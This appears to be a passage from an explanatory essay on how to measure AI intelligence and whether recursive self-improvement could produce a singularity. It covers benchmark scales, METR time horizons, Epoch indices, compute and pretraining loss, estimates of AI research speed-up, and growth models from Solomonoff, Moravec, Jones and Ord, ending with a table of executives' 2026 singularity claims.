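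One way to avoid weights is to rank one mind above another only if it is at least as good at everything. This leaves many pairs unranked, including Astra and Fable. But it does rank Good's ultraintelligent machine above every human, since that machine surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Müller's objection therefore only slightly weakens the definition of superintelligence. It is a more serious problem for claims about earlier machines, such as Chalmers's illustration in which each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last.

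According to Ord's summary, François Chollet proposed in 2019 that intelligence is the ability to learn a wide variety of skills efficiently. On this definition, researchers should instead measure capability per unit of input, where inputs include training data, knowledge that the designers built in, and computing power. Suppose two programs play chess equally well, one after a thousand practice games and the other after ten million. They would get the same score on a capability test, but on Chollet's view the first has shown far more intelligence.

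Chollet's proposal is close to what people mean when they call a child bright. For forecasts about the singularity, though, capability is the better measure, because a slow learner with enough data could do the same research as a fast one and change the world as much. Learning efficiency matters most where examples are scarce, as they are for founding a new science. Chollet's measure also needs weights for different skills, since one system may learn languages more efficiently and another games.

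### Putting numbers on the ranking

Even a complete ranking would not show how fast intelligence was growing. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that researchers need an interval scale for that, on which each additional unit means the same amount of improvement, just as each additional degree Celsius means the same amount of warming. Most AI tests, or benchmarks, report the share of tasks that a model completes. A higher share is evidence that a model is better, but Lewis points out that a small increase in the score could reflect a very large gain in ability or almost none. If the task is to make a scientific breakthrough, going from 0 to 1 percent matters much more than going from 50 to 51.

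Chess has an unusually good system of measurement, and it still has this problem. In the Bradley–Terry model, which underlies chess ratings, each player has a strength, and the odds that one beats another equal the ratio of their strengths. Elo ratings are the logarithm of that strength, with 400 points to each factor of ten. Consider a program that gains 100 Elo points a year and plays against an opponent who never improves:

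| Year | Elo lead over the opponent | Strength relative to the opponent | Expected share of points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −800 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 4 | −400 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 12 | 400 | 10 | 91% |
| 16 | 800 | 100 | 99% |

The program's progress is linear when measured in Elo, exponential when measured in strength, and an S-curve when measured by its share of the points. In year 16, three observers could look at the same games and conclude, respectively, that its improvement was steady, that it was accelerating rapidly, and that it had stopped.

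Toby Walsh defines the singularity as the point at which machine intelligence starts to grow exponentially. This definition means nothing until someone chooses a scale for intelligence, because relabelling the levels can turn steady growth into exponential growth. Economic output at least has an agreed unit. A definition that requires machines to surpass people at every intellectual activity avoids the problem, because it refers to a level rather than a rate of growth.

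### What a change of scale cannot remove

In August 2026 Ord showed that one feature of growth, whether it becomes infinite in a finite time, stays the same under many changes of scale. For example, the hyperbola from the first section reaches 10 in year 9, 100 in year 9.9 and infinity in year 10. Its logarithm (to base 10) is 1 in year 9, 2 in year 9.9 and 3 in year 9.99. The logarithm climbs far more slowly, but it also becomes infinite in year 10.

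This happens because a quantity and its logarithm grow without limit together. Ord calls two measures "similar" if, whenever either grows without limit, so does the other. If one of two similar measures reaches infinity at a finite date, the other does so at the same date. But whether growth is super-exponential can depend on the scale, since the logarithm of a double exponential grows only exponentially.

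The result is useful for theory but little help in interpreting data, because no set of measurements can show that a quantity grows without limit. Measurements can show acceleration over a few years, but whether they do can depend on the scale used.

Some measures are not similar to each other. Ord's example is reliability. A machine that completes 99 percent of its tasks correctly fails once per 100 tasks on average. At 99.9 percent it fails once per 1,000, and at 100 percent it never fails. Suppose that it starts at 90 percent and improves by one percentage point a year:

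| Year | Tasks completed correctly | Average tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 |
| 5 | 95% | 20 |
| 9 | 99% | 100 |
| 9.9 | 99.9% | 1,000 |
| 10 | 100% | infinite |

The middle column rises in a straight line. The right-hand column is the same hyperbola as before, multiplied by ten, and it has a finite-time singularity in year 10. Nothing about the machine itself has become infinite, and a calculator that never gets a sum wrong has the same infinite score.

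Ord borrows the physicists' term "coordinate singularity" for an infinity that comes from how something is measured. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained an infinity at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it came only from his choice of coordinates. The infinity at the black hole's centre does not go away when the coordinates change.

An infinity of this kind could appear in a measure that the Italian company Translated has presented as evidence of an approaching singularity. The company times how long professional translators spend checking and correcting each word of a machine translation. The average fell from about 3.5 seconds in 2015 to about 2 seconds in 2022, while checking a good human translation takes about 1 second. If the decline continued in a straight line, the average would reach 1 second around 2027. Anyone who subtracted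 that second and counted words per second of correction would then see the figure go to infinity. That would mean that machines translated as well as professionals, which is important for translators, but it would not show whether machines can do research. Below 1 second, the measure would mostly reflect how fast people read.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of general AI ability, the time horizon, uses human working time as its unit. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, introduced it in 2025 in a paper by a team that included Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it works:

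1. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages their times. If it has no reliable times for a task, it uses estimates.
2. An AI system attempts each task six times.
3. Researchers fit an S-shaped curve that relates the system's chance of success to the time people needed.
4. The task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent is the system's time horizon.

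The result measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the system works alone. AI systems usually finish the tasks several times faster than people do. A system also doesn't have an even chance on every task as long as its horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

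In early 2025 the leading models had a horizon of about 50 minutes, which had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026 models such as GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months.

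Time horizons are easy to understand, but equal multiples of them are not equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and found that difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Rapid growth in the time horizon might mean only that models had reached a range where difficulty rises slowly.

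The figures for the best models are also imprecise. Cotra gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. By January 2026, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, but they were too easy to put an upper limit on what the model could do.

In November, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in an update whose title describes the relevant abilities as "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Some of the new tasks require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models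 also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two examples, but a self-improving AI would have to do this kind of work, since researchers must choose which questions to pursue as well as write code.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the benchmark with data from inside AI companies. At an 80 percent success rate, horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. This shows that the horizon depends heavily on the kind of work, and METR itself expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. METR's figures may still be right for its own tasks, which are self-contained and have answers that a computer can check.

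The time horizon also resembles Ord's example of tasks per failure. If it became infinite, the system could do the kinds of task in METR's collection perfectly, however long they were, but it might still lack creativity or learn slowly from experience.

### Indices that combine benchmarks

A single benchmark soon stops being useful because the best models approach a perfect score. Researchers therefore combine many benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Ho and colleagues published in December 2025, sets out a method for doing this, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is based on it. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the index can estimate a model's overall score from results on only some of the benchmarks.

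The technique, item response theory, comes from educational testing. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a similar index of mathematical ability:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

P is the chance that a model answers a question correctly, θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A computer finds the values of θ, b and a that best fit all the results. If a = 1, a model has a 50 percent chance of correctly answering a question at its own level, 73 percent for one that is a unit easier and 27 percent for one that is a unit harder.

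With a = 1, this is the chess model with questions in place of opponents. The odds of a correct answer are e^θ/e^b, so ability, like an Elo rating, is on a logarithmic scale. Steady growth in the index means exponential growth in the odds of answering any particular question correctly. The zero point and the size of a unit are also arbitrary, so a model that scores 160 is not twice as able as one that scores 80. Epoch AI scaled its mathematics index to match the ECI by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score to 130 and GPT-5's to 150.

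Epoch AI used four measures to test whether progress had accelerated: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, the mathematics index and an index based on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems. It fitted eight curves to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola, and checked how well they predicted later results. The first three measures showed acceleration. A pair of straight lines usually fitted best, one for ordinary models and a steeper one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On WeirdML, which allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, a single straight line fitted best, though Epoch AI had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

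Several other curves that bend upwards fitted almost as well on any one measure, so the data cannot establish the shape of the acceleration. Its size is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that progress on the ECI became 90 percent faster in April 2024, while progress on METR's horizon became 40 percent faster that October. The estimates may differ partly because the tests cover different things and partly because they use different scales. Measures with different units agree that progress in programming and mathematics sped up, so that finding is fairly secure, but the figure of "almost twice as fast" applies only to the ECI.

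A high score on the index does not guarantee competence outside the tests. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the organisation's standard for employees.

### Computing power and training loss

Computing power has a real unit, the number of calculations, and an obvious zero, so it avoids the problem of scale. But it measures what goes into a model, not what the model can do. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that they included some of the most capable models in the world at the time. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that this figure covers all stages of training. Kaplan attributed most of the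 recent growth in ability to better algorithms, which a count of operations leaves out.

Effective compute is an attempt to count software improvements as well as training compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that software improves when a model needs less training compute to reach the same ability. If a new method needs a sixth of the operations, 10^26 operations with the new method are equivalent to 6 × 10^26 with the old one. Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency was improving about sixfold a year. At that rate, a company that trained a model with the same 10^26 operations every year would have 36 times as much effective compute after two years.

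But efficiency has no single value, because some methods help large models more than small ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses an estimate of the gain from replacing the LSTM, an older neural network design, with the transformer, which most current models use. The estimated gain was about 6-fold at 10^15 operations, 28-fold at 10^17, and 91-fold at the scale of the original transformer in 2017. A figure for effective compute therefore depends on the scale of the comparison. It also doesn't measure what the extra compute would achieve. Ord points out that with present methods, even unlimited effective compute might not produce a system that was good at work that lacks a clear procedure for judging the results.

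In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that companies use pretraining loss to help decide when to slow down. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it does so. Lower is better. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied that loss is an excellent research tool but misses what a model learns from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which it practises tasks and receives rewards for success. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the figures for four OpenAI models, with their scores on a capability index called AECI:

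| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but are 15.5 points apart in ability. GPT-4.5 has by far the lowest loss but is only third in ability, so loss does not rank these models in order of ability. Kaplan also warned that companies can change a model's loss by altering how they train or evaluate it, and that a limit on loss could push them towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

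The loss figures and the capability indices also gave different results for the most recent progress. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss data depart from their earlier trend, while neither the ECI nor METR's own index does. METR tentatively attributes the discrepancy to differences in how well models use the chance to write more before answering.

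### The speed of AI research

Good's argument depends only on how well machines can design machines. Researchers could therefore measure how much AI contributes to AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks cannot show this, because the evidence is inside the companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of the company's AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power.

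The share of research done by AI has clear end points at 0% and 100%, but values between them can mislead. AI could write nearly all of a company's code while the pace of research still depended on how quickly people chose experiments or computers ran them. The share could also grow because the company had found more small jobs for AI, without people doing any less.

The speed of research is closer to what matters. METR tried to estimate it in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's progress at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised METR. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration, which Lifland and colleagues take to mean that AI alone had sped up progress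 about 1.7 times.

The comparison with the past still depends on a scale, because saying that progress this year was twice as fast as in 2024 requires deciding that this year's improvement was twice as large. Estimating the effect of AI can avoid this. If a company takes six months to build a model that would have taken it twelve months without AI, its research is twice as fast. Rescaling intelligence doesn't change that result, because both figures are in months. The comparison only requires a way to tell when the company has reached the same level, and a ranking is enough for that.

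This would give Good's followers a precise threshold, such as AI research going ten times as fast as it would with human researchers alone. But, like Kurzweil's definition, it would depend on the pace of research rather than on intelligence, so a large workforce of copied human minds could meet it.

Nobody can observe how long the same work would have taken without AI, so METR had to infer it from records, the judgement of Anthropic's staff, and its own judgement. Much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate.

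## What it takes for self-improvement to run away

AI might double the pace of AI research once, or double it again with every better system. Only repeated doubling would be a runaway, and even an exact figure for how much AI speeds up research would not show whether that will happen. Since the 1980s, researchers have built models to find out what separates the two cases. In nearly all of them, better AI leads to more research, but either the remaining improvements get harder to find or each one takes time that more research cannot shorten.

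### Doublings that keep halving

Ray Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) gave one of the first models of runaway self-improvement. At the time, the cost of computing halved about every four years. Solomonoff imagined enough machines with human-level skill in computer science to match the whole human profession. This would double the number of researchers, so he reasoned that the next halving would take two years.

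Ord gives a simpler version of the model, in which AI does all the research into the computers it runs on. As in Chalmers's speed explosion, the doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on, for a total of 4 years.

Solomonoff's own version is more careful, because AI researchers cost money:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = ac

Here c is the size of the research community, with the human profession alone counting as 1. A dollar buys x units of computing, and R is the rate of spending on AI researchers. The constant a is 0.173, which makes computing per dollar double every four years as long as only humans do the research. The first equation adds AI researchers as fast as the money can buy them, and the second makes the growth rate of computing per dollar proportional to the number of researchers. Starting from c = 1 and x = 1, they combine into

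dc/dt = a(c² − 1)/2 + R

The c² term produces a finite-time singularity, however small the budget. If R is 1, enough to buy the equivalent of the human profession in one year at the starting price, c becomes infinite in under 5 years. With a tenth of that budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth, between 21 and 22. The delay grows much more slowly than the budget shrinks because cheaper computing soon accounts for most of the progress.

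Solomonoff guessed that the hardware to match one human brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines would have cost $100 billion, but falling prices would bring that down to $100 million by 2025. If human-level software existed by then, and $10 million were spent each year, his equations would reach infinity 11 years later, in about 2036. He took this to mean that the equations would break down before that date, though he thought it very likely that the research community could grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

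A small change to Ord's version removes the infinity. Suppose no doubling can take less than a month, because engineers need that long to make and install faster machines. The first five doublings take as long as before. The sixth, which would have taken about three weeks, now takes a month, and so does every later one.

| End of year | Speed with no floor | Speed with a floor of one month |
|---|---|---|
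| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | infinite | 64 |
| 5 | – | about 262,000 |
| 6 | – | about 1.1 billion |

From late in year 4, growth is an ordinary exponential, with speed rising about 4,000-fold a year. Speed is finite at every date, but anyone living through year 5 would hardly notice the difference from growth that reaches infinity.

### How quickly the times must shrink

A singularity does not require the time to halve at every step. Moravec's first model in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999) assumes that people and computers both add to the world's knowledge, and that each addition multiplies the speed of computers. Knowledge then grows linearly at first, then roughly exponentially as computers overtake people, and reaches infinity at a fixed date.

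Moravec soon decided that the assumption was too optimistic, since new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete. He weakened it and was surprised to find that the model still produced a singularity. If computing power grew only as the square of knowledge, the model still reached infinity in finite time. Growth was merely exponential only when computing power grew no faster than knowledge. Moravec (2003) later showed in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* that any exponent above 1 gives a singularity, as with p in the first section.

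According to Ord, he also found roughly how much faster each generation of machines has to be. Suppose the first generation takes a year to design its successor. If the nth generation is n times as fast as the first, the designs take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The total grows without limit, but very slowly. A thousand generations take 7.5 years and a million take 14.4. If the speeds instead rise as the squares (4 times, 9 times, 16 times), infinitely many generations fit into 1.64 years. For the total to stay finite, speed has to grow at least slightly faster than n log n.

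Kurzweil preferred an equation that falls just short of a singularity:

dA/dt = kA log A

He suggested it in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec, part of which Sandberg quotes. Kurzweil's example was a network. If the number of users doubles, twice as many people benefit, but the network becomes only slightly more valuable to each of them. He therefore took the total value of a network with n users to be proportional to n log n. The growth rate of A is likewise proportional to log A, which rises by the same amount each time A doubles, so the hundredth doubling takes about a tenth as long as the tenth. The doubling times shrink roughly like 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Their sum has no limit, so A grows double-exponentially without ever becoming infinite. If the growth rate were proportional to the square of log A instead, A would become infinite in a finite time.

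Kurzweil stopped there mainly because he ruled out infinite knowledge, but Sandberg finds a weakness in Kurzweil's original 2001 model, where computing resources grow at a fixed exponential rate regardless of knowledge. If growing knowledge also made the economy richer and so increased those resources, the model would have a finite-time singularity.

Ord thinks the A log A equation could describe AI researchers if each one became slightly more productive as their number grew. But he adds that growth would easily fall below the rate this equation gives if ideas got even slightly harder to find.

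### More researchers against harder ideas

Economists have a standard way to include that tendency. In 1995 Charles Jones proposed this equation for the growth of technology:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The power λ is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The power β is above 0 because ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate of A falls as A rises, so there is no explosion or even lasting exponential growth.

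AI changes this by making the number of researchers depend on A. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research a given amount of computing can do, and let C be the amount of computing. Once AI does all the research, the labour supply is

L = CA

Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, this is the growth model from the first section with exponent p = 1 + λ − β. If λ is larger than β, the exponent is above 1 and growth runs away.

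If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many researchers, which raises the growth rate by 52 percent. New ideas also become harder to find, which lowers it by 24 percent. The net rise is 15 percent, so each doubling takes 87 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, infinitely many doublings fit into slightly less than four years. If β is 0.8 instead, the growing difficulty of finding ideas outweighs the effect of adding researchers. Each doubling then takes 15 percent longer than the last, and the tenth takes 21 months if the first again takes six.

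In this model, AI researchers become cheaper to run and therefore more numerous, but no more intelligent, which is why Ord calls the result an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion. Economists have a practical reason to model efficiency, because they can measure it without agreeing on a scale for intelligence. Ord regards the model as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. But this holds only if the rest of the model is right, and the model has no term for the time an experiment takes.

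### Estimates of the returns to research

Only the ratio of λ to β determines whether growth runs away, and it can be estimated from past growth. If a technology has improved at a steady rate, growth in research effort must have exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The ratio is then the number of times the technology doubled divided by the number of times research effort doubled.

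Computer chips are the best-known case. The eighteenfold fall in the productivity of chip research is poor evidence against a runaway, though *Against the singularity hypothesis* cites it as such. The figure comes from a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. To keep Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014, research effort had to rise eighteenfold, which is just over four doublings. At one doubling every two years, chips doubled about 21 times in that period, so the ratio of chip doublings to effort doublings is about 5, far above the threshold. In this model, if each doubling of chip performance had also doubled the number of researchers, progress would have accelerated sharply.

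The same method gives the opposite answer for the economy as a whole. Bloom's team found that economy-wide research productivity halves about every thirteen years, so research has to double in that time to keep growth steady. Each doubling raises the economy's productivity by perhaps a fifth, or about a quarter of a doubling. A feedback loop with returns that low would fizzle out.

AI software seems to be closer to chips. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, used evidence on how much research has improved AI algorithms, and concluded that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. The estimate depends heavily on what counts as research effort. Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency improves sixfold a year, or about 2.6 doublings. If effort means the number of researchers, and this doubles each year, the ratio of efficiency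 doublings to effort doublings is 2.6. If effort means the computing power used for experiments, and this grows eightfold a year, the ratio is less than 0.9. (Both growth rates for effort are illustrative.) The choice matters because an explosion driven by software alone would have many more researchers but no more chips.

In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated how large such an explosion would be, based on how much AI would speed up research at first, how strong the returns would be, and how far software could improve before reaching its limits. They gave it about a 60 percent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance of compressing more than ten. These are informed guesses about several uncertain quantities, but they show that people who take a software explosion seriously do not necessarily expect it to go very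 far.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to the rest of the economy, where progress in one field helps research in others and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if these two kinds of feedback together outweigh diminishing returns, even if neither could do so alone. In a simple simulation matched to trends in AI, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation of research in other sectors led to a singularity within six years. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn this result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough, but how fast AI can take over the remaining tasks is much of what the two sides dispute.

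Forethought estimates the chance that each of three feedback loops would sustain acceleration without the others: about 50 percent for better software, 65 percent for better chip technology and 80 percent for producing more chips. The order makes sense because a company can build a second chip factory without a new idea, so chip production is least affected by ideas getting harder to find. It is also the slowest loop, because factories take years to build. In a review of growth models, Trammell and Korinek reach a similar conclusion about the whole economy. They find that automating production, so that machines can make more machines, would be enough to raise growth dramatically, but automating research alone might not be.

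### Chips, experiments and retraining

Jones's equation unrealistically allows progress to go arbitrarily fast if enough researchers work at once. This hardly matters for human researchers but matters a great deal for AI. With λ = 0.6, a million times as many researchers would make progress about 4,000 times as fast, completing a year's work in a little over two hours.

The economist Phil Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, objects that much research has to happen in sequence. His example is a team of engineers trying to make a robot factory more productive. However many engineers join, they will not double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, build them and test them, probably several times over. Better tools, such as an accurate simulator of the production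 line, would let more people work in parallel, but somebody has to develop those tools first.

Trammell therefore adds to the model a limit on how many researchers the existing tools can keep usefully busy. If the limit rises at least as fast as the number of AI researchers, the standard result still holds. If it rises more slowly than that but faster than technology as a whole, an explosion still occurs, but a slower one. If it rises only fast enough to support exponential growth, automating research raises the growth rate but does not make growth accelerate indefinitely. Past data on chips or software cannot distinguish these cases, because human researchers have usually been too few to reach the limit. Trammell suggests giving the same research problem to larger and larger groups of AI agents to see when extra agents start to duplicate work.

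Solomonoff had expected the opposite. In an afterthought to his paper, he argued that a machine with n times the capacity would do far more than n times the science, because its parts could share everything they know, while human scientists mostly have to talk to each other. Trammell agrees that AI researchers might be much easier to coordinate, since copies start with the same knowledge and can share their records without years of training. But he expects this to raise the limit once, by a large amount, rather than remove it. Copies also tend to make the same mistakes, and Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr did.

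Solomonoff makes a good point about thinking and discussion, but experiments are a separate constraint. Many of the calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier results, so adding chips can shorten a run only up to a point, though it allows more runs at the same time. If the number of chips is fixed, using more of them to run AI researchers leaves fewer for experiments.

Retraining is the longest step in many versions of the loop, since training a leading model from scratch takes months. Eth and Davidson examined both retraining and the cost of experiments, and found possible ways around them. Better algorithms reduce the computation a training run needs, so runs could get shorter. But if a new method halves the computation needed, a company must choose between training an equally good model in half the time and training a better one in the same time.

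AI can also improve without training a new model from scratch, either through further training of an existing model or by redesigning the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Ord accepts that a round of such changes might take only seconds, but he expects the gains to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. He contrasts this with designing a successor to the machines that now print the finest chips, which might take decades. These workarounds show that a generation need not take months, but not that the time can keep shrinking forever.

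### Ord's theorem

Generation time is the time one round of the self-improvement loop takes, from one AI system to the successor it helps to build. In the equations so far, apart from the examples with separate generations, every tiny improvement immediately speeds up the next one. Ord replaces this continuous growth with steps. In round n, which takes a time T_n, ability rises by an amount ΔA_n. He then proves that ability becomes infinite at a finite date if, and only if, two conditions hold:

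1. The generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total.
2. The gains ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … add up without limit.

If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many generations can end before any given date. Each adds a finite amount of ability, so ability is still finite on that date. If the gains have a finite total, ability never passes a certain level, no matter how many generations there are. But if the generation times have a finite total and the gains do not, infinitely many generations end before a fixed date, and ability has passed every finite level by then.

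Meeting one condition does not make up for failing the other. Suppose that each generation takes a year and ability, which starts at 10, squares every time. It reaches 100, then 10,000, then 100 million, and after ten years it is a 1 followed by 1,024 zeros. During the tenth year it doubles about every five hours on average, but it never becomes infinite, because each generation still takes a year. In the continuous model, by contrast, the solution to the corresponding equation, with p = 2, is a hyperbola with a singularity. Now suppose that the first generation takes a year, generation n takes 1/n^1.01 years, and successive generations add 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on to ability. Progress is very slow for a long time, but ability becomes infinite after about a hundred years.

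Ord concludes that shrinking generation times, more than growing gains, produce a singularity. He is right about the mathematics, but whether a model has a singularity is a poor guide to how far ability would rise in practice. If each generation adds just 1 to ability, and the times halve from two years, ability becomes infinite in year 4. But after thirty generations it has risen by only 30, and the latest generation took about an eighth of a second. No real loop could keep speeding up like that. By contrast, the system that squared its ability every year would have changed the world beyond recognition without a singularity.

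The theorem's most useful implication is that there can be no singularity if every generation takes at least some minimum time, whatever λ and β are. Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely, because each kind of improvement seems to need a certain amount of time. If there is one, strong feedback normally produces growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite, which is a rare exception in the continuous equations.

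### Phases of an explosion

A floor on generation time and a ceiling on ability would not usually take effect at the same moment. Assuming that each generation improves ability by a constant percentage, Ord describes an explosion in four phases:

- Human researchers do all the work, and ability grows exponentially at a human pace.
- AI does more and more of it and generation times fall, so the growth rate climbs and growth is super-exponential.
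- Generation times reach their floor. Growth is exponential again, but at a machine's pace.
- Ability approaches its ceiling, and the curve levels off as an S-curve does.

The example with a floor of one month follows this pattern from the second phase on. Growth accelerates for a little less than four years. If the ceiling were a billion times the starting level, fast exponential growth would continue for about two more years before slowing.

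Ord lists several possible ceilings. The laws of physics limit what any mind can do with the resources of one star, and the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of that limit. The best possible neural network might be well below what other kinds of software could achieve on the same chip. Some skills may need data that nobody has collected. Even a fast explosion could therefore stop at very different levels, depending on which ceiling it reached first, and some of those levels might not be superintelligence.

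### What early measurements can show

An accelerating growth rate doesn't always lead to a singularity. Suppose a company's main measure of AI ability grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the month after that. Ord points out that if the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, ability would follow the curve e^(0.05t²), where t is the number of months. It would be about 1,300 times its starting level after a year, but it would never become infinite. Someone who knew only the equation dA/dt = kA^p would mistake this growth for a sign that p is above 1 and a singularity is coming.

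More months of data would not settle whether there will be a singularity. In the continuous models, that depends on how long ability takes to climb through every level to infinity, and in Ord's theorem it depends on the sum of all the generation times. Any finite record leaves out infinitely many terms of that sum. A loop that looks weak today could strengthen later, and one that looks explosive could reach its minimum generation time next year.

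The condition is also hard to test in practice, because nobody can measure λ and β precisely enough to tell a p of 1.1, which gives a singularity, from a p of 0.99, which does not.

Ord still counts a measured exponent above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 as some evidence against. He would also look at whether the exponent is rising or falling, and how much further generation times could shrink. He suggests that governments could require leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. These reports would be more informative than charts of rising scores. If generation times have stopped falling while ability keeps growing by a steady percentage each round, the acceleration is probably over.

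### A steady speed-up without a singularity

Even without a singularity, AI research could go much faster than people can cope with. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speed-up never grew, the curve of progress would keep the same shape, but each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace. Ord warns that this would bring many of the dangers of an intelligence explosion. If a government took two years to write and pass a law on AI, the systems it had in mind at the start would be twenty years out of date, measured at the human pace, when the law passed.

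Solomonoff also worried about progress that fell short of the infinity in his equations. The previous century had produced relativity, cars, aircraft, quantum mechanics, space travel, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers, any one of which might take a person years to understand. He asked readers to imagine all of them arriving in a single year, and thought a research community a hundred times as large could produce them that quickly. If λ were 0.5, that community would work only ten times as fast, and the same inventions would take ten years.

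## Whether the singularity has begun, by each measure

Several technology executives said in 2026 that the singularity had begun, but only some of them named a criterion. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) quotes most of these executives. By the end of that year, nobody had measured a tenfold speedup in AI research.

| Speaker | Date | Claim | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | June 2025 | Humanity is past the event horizon and the takeoff has started | No threshold given |
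| Elon Musk | January 2026 | "We have entered the singularity" | None given |
| Sam Altman | July 2026 | "We're now, like, in the singularity" | None given |
| Patrick and John Collison, Stripe | August 2026 | The world entered it on 1 January | A break in long-run trends |
| Jack Clark, Anthropic | October 2026 | It began this year | AI speeds up science until people struggle to keep up |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | 2026 | Humanity is in its foothills | None given |
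| Sam Altman | December 2026 | Humanity is on its eve | Models become much smarter than people |

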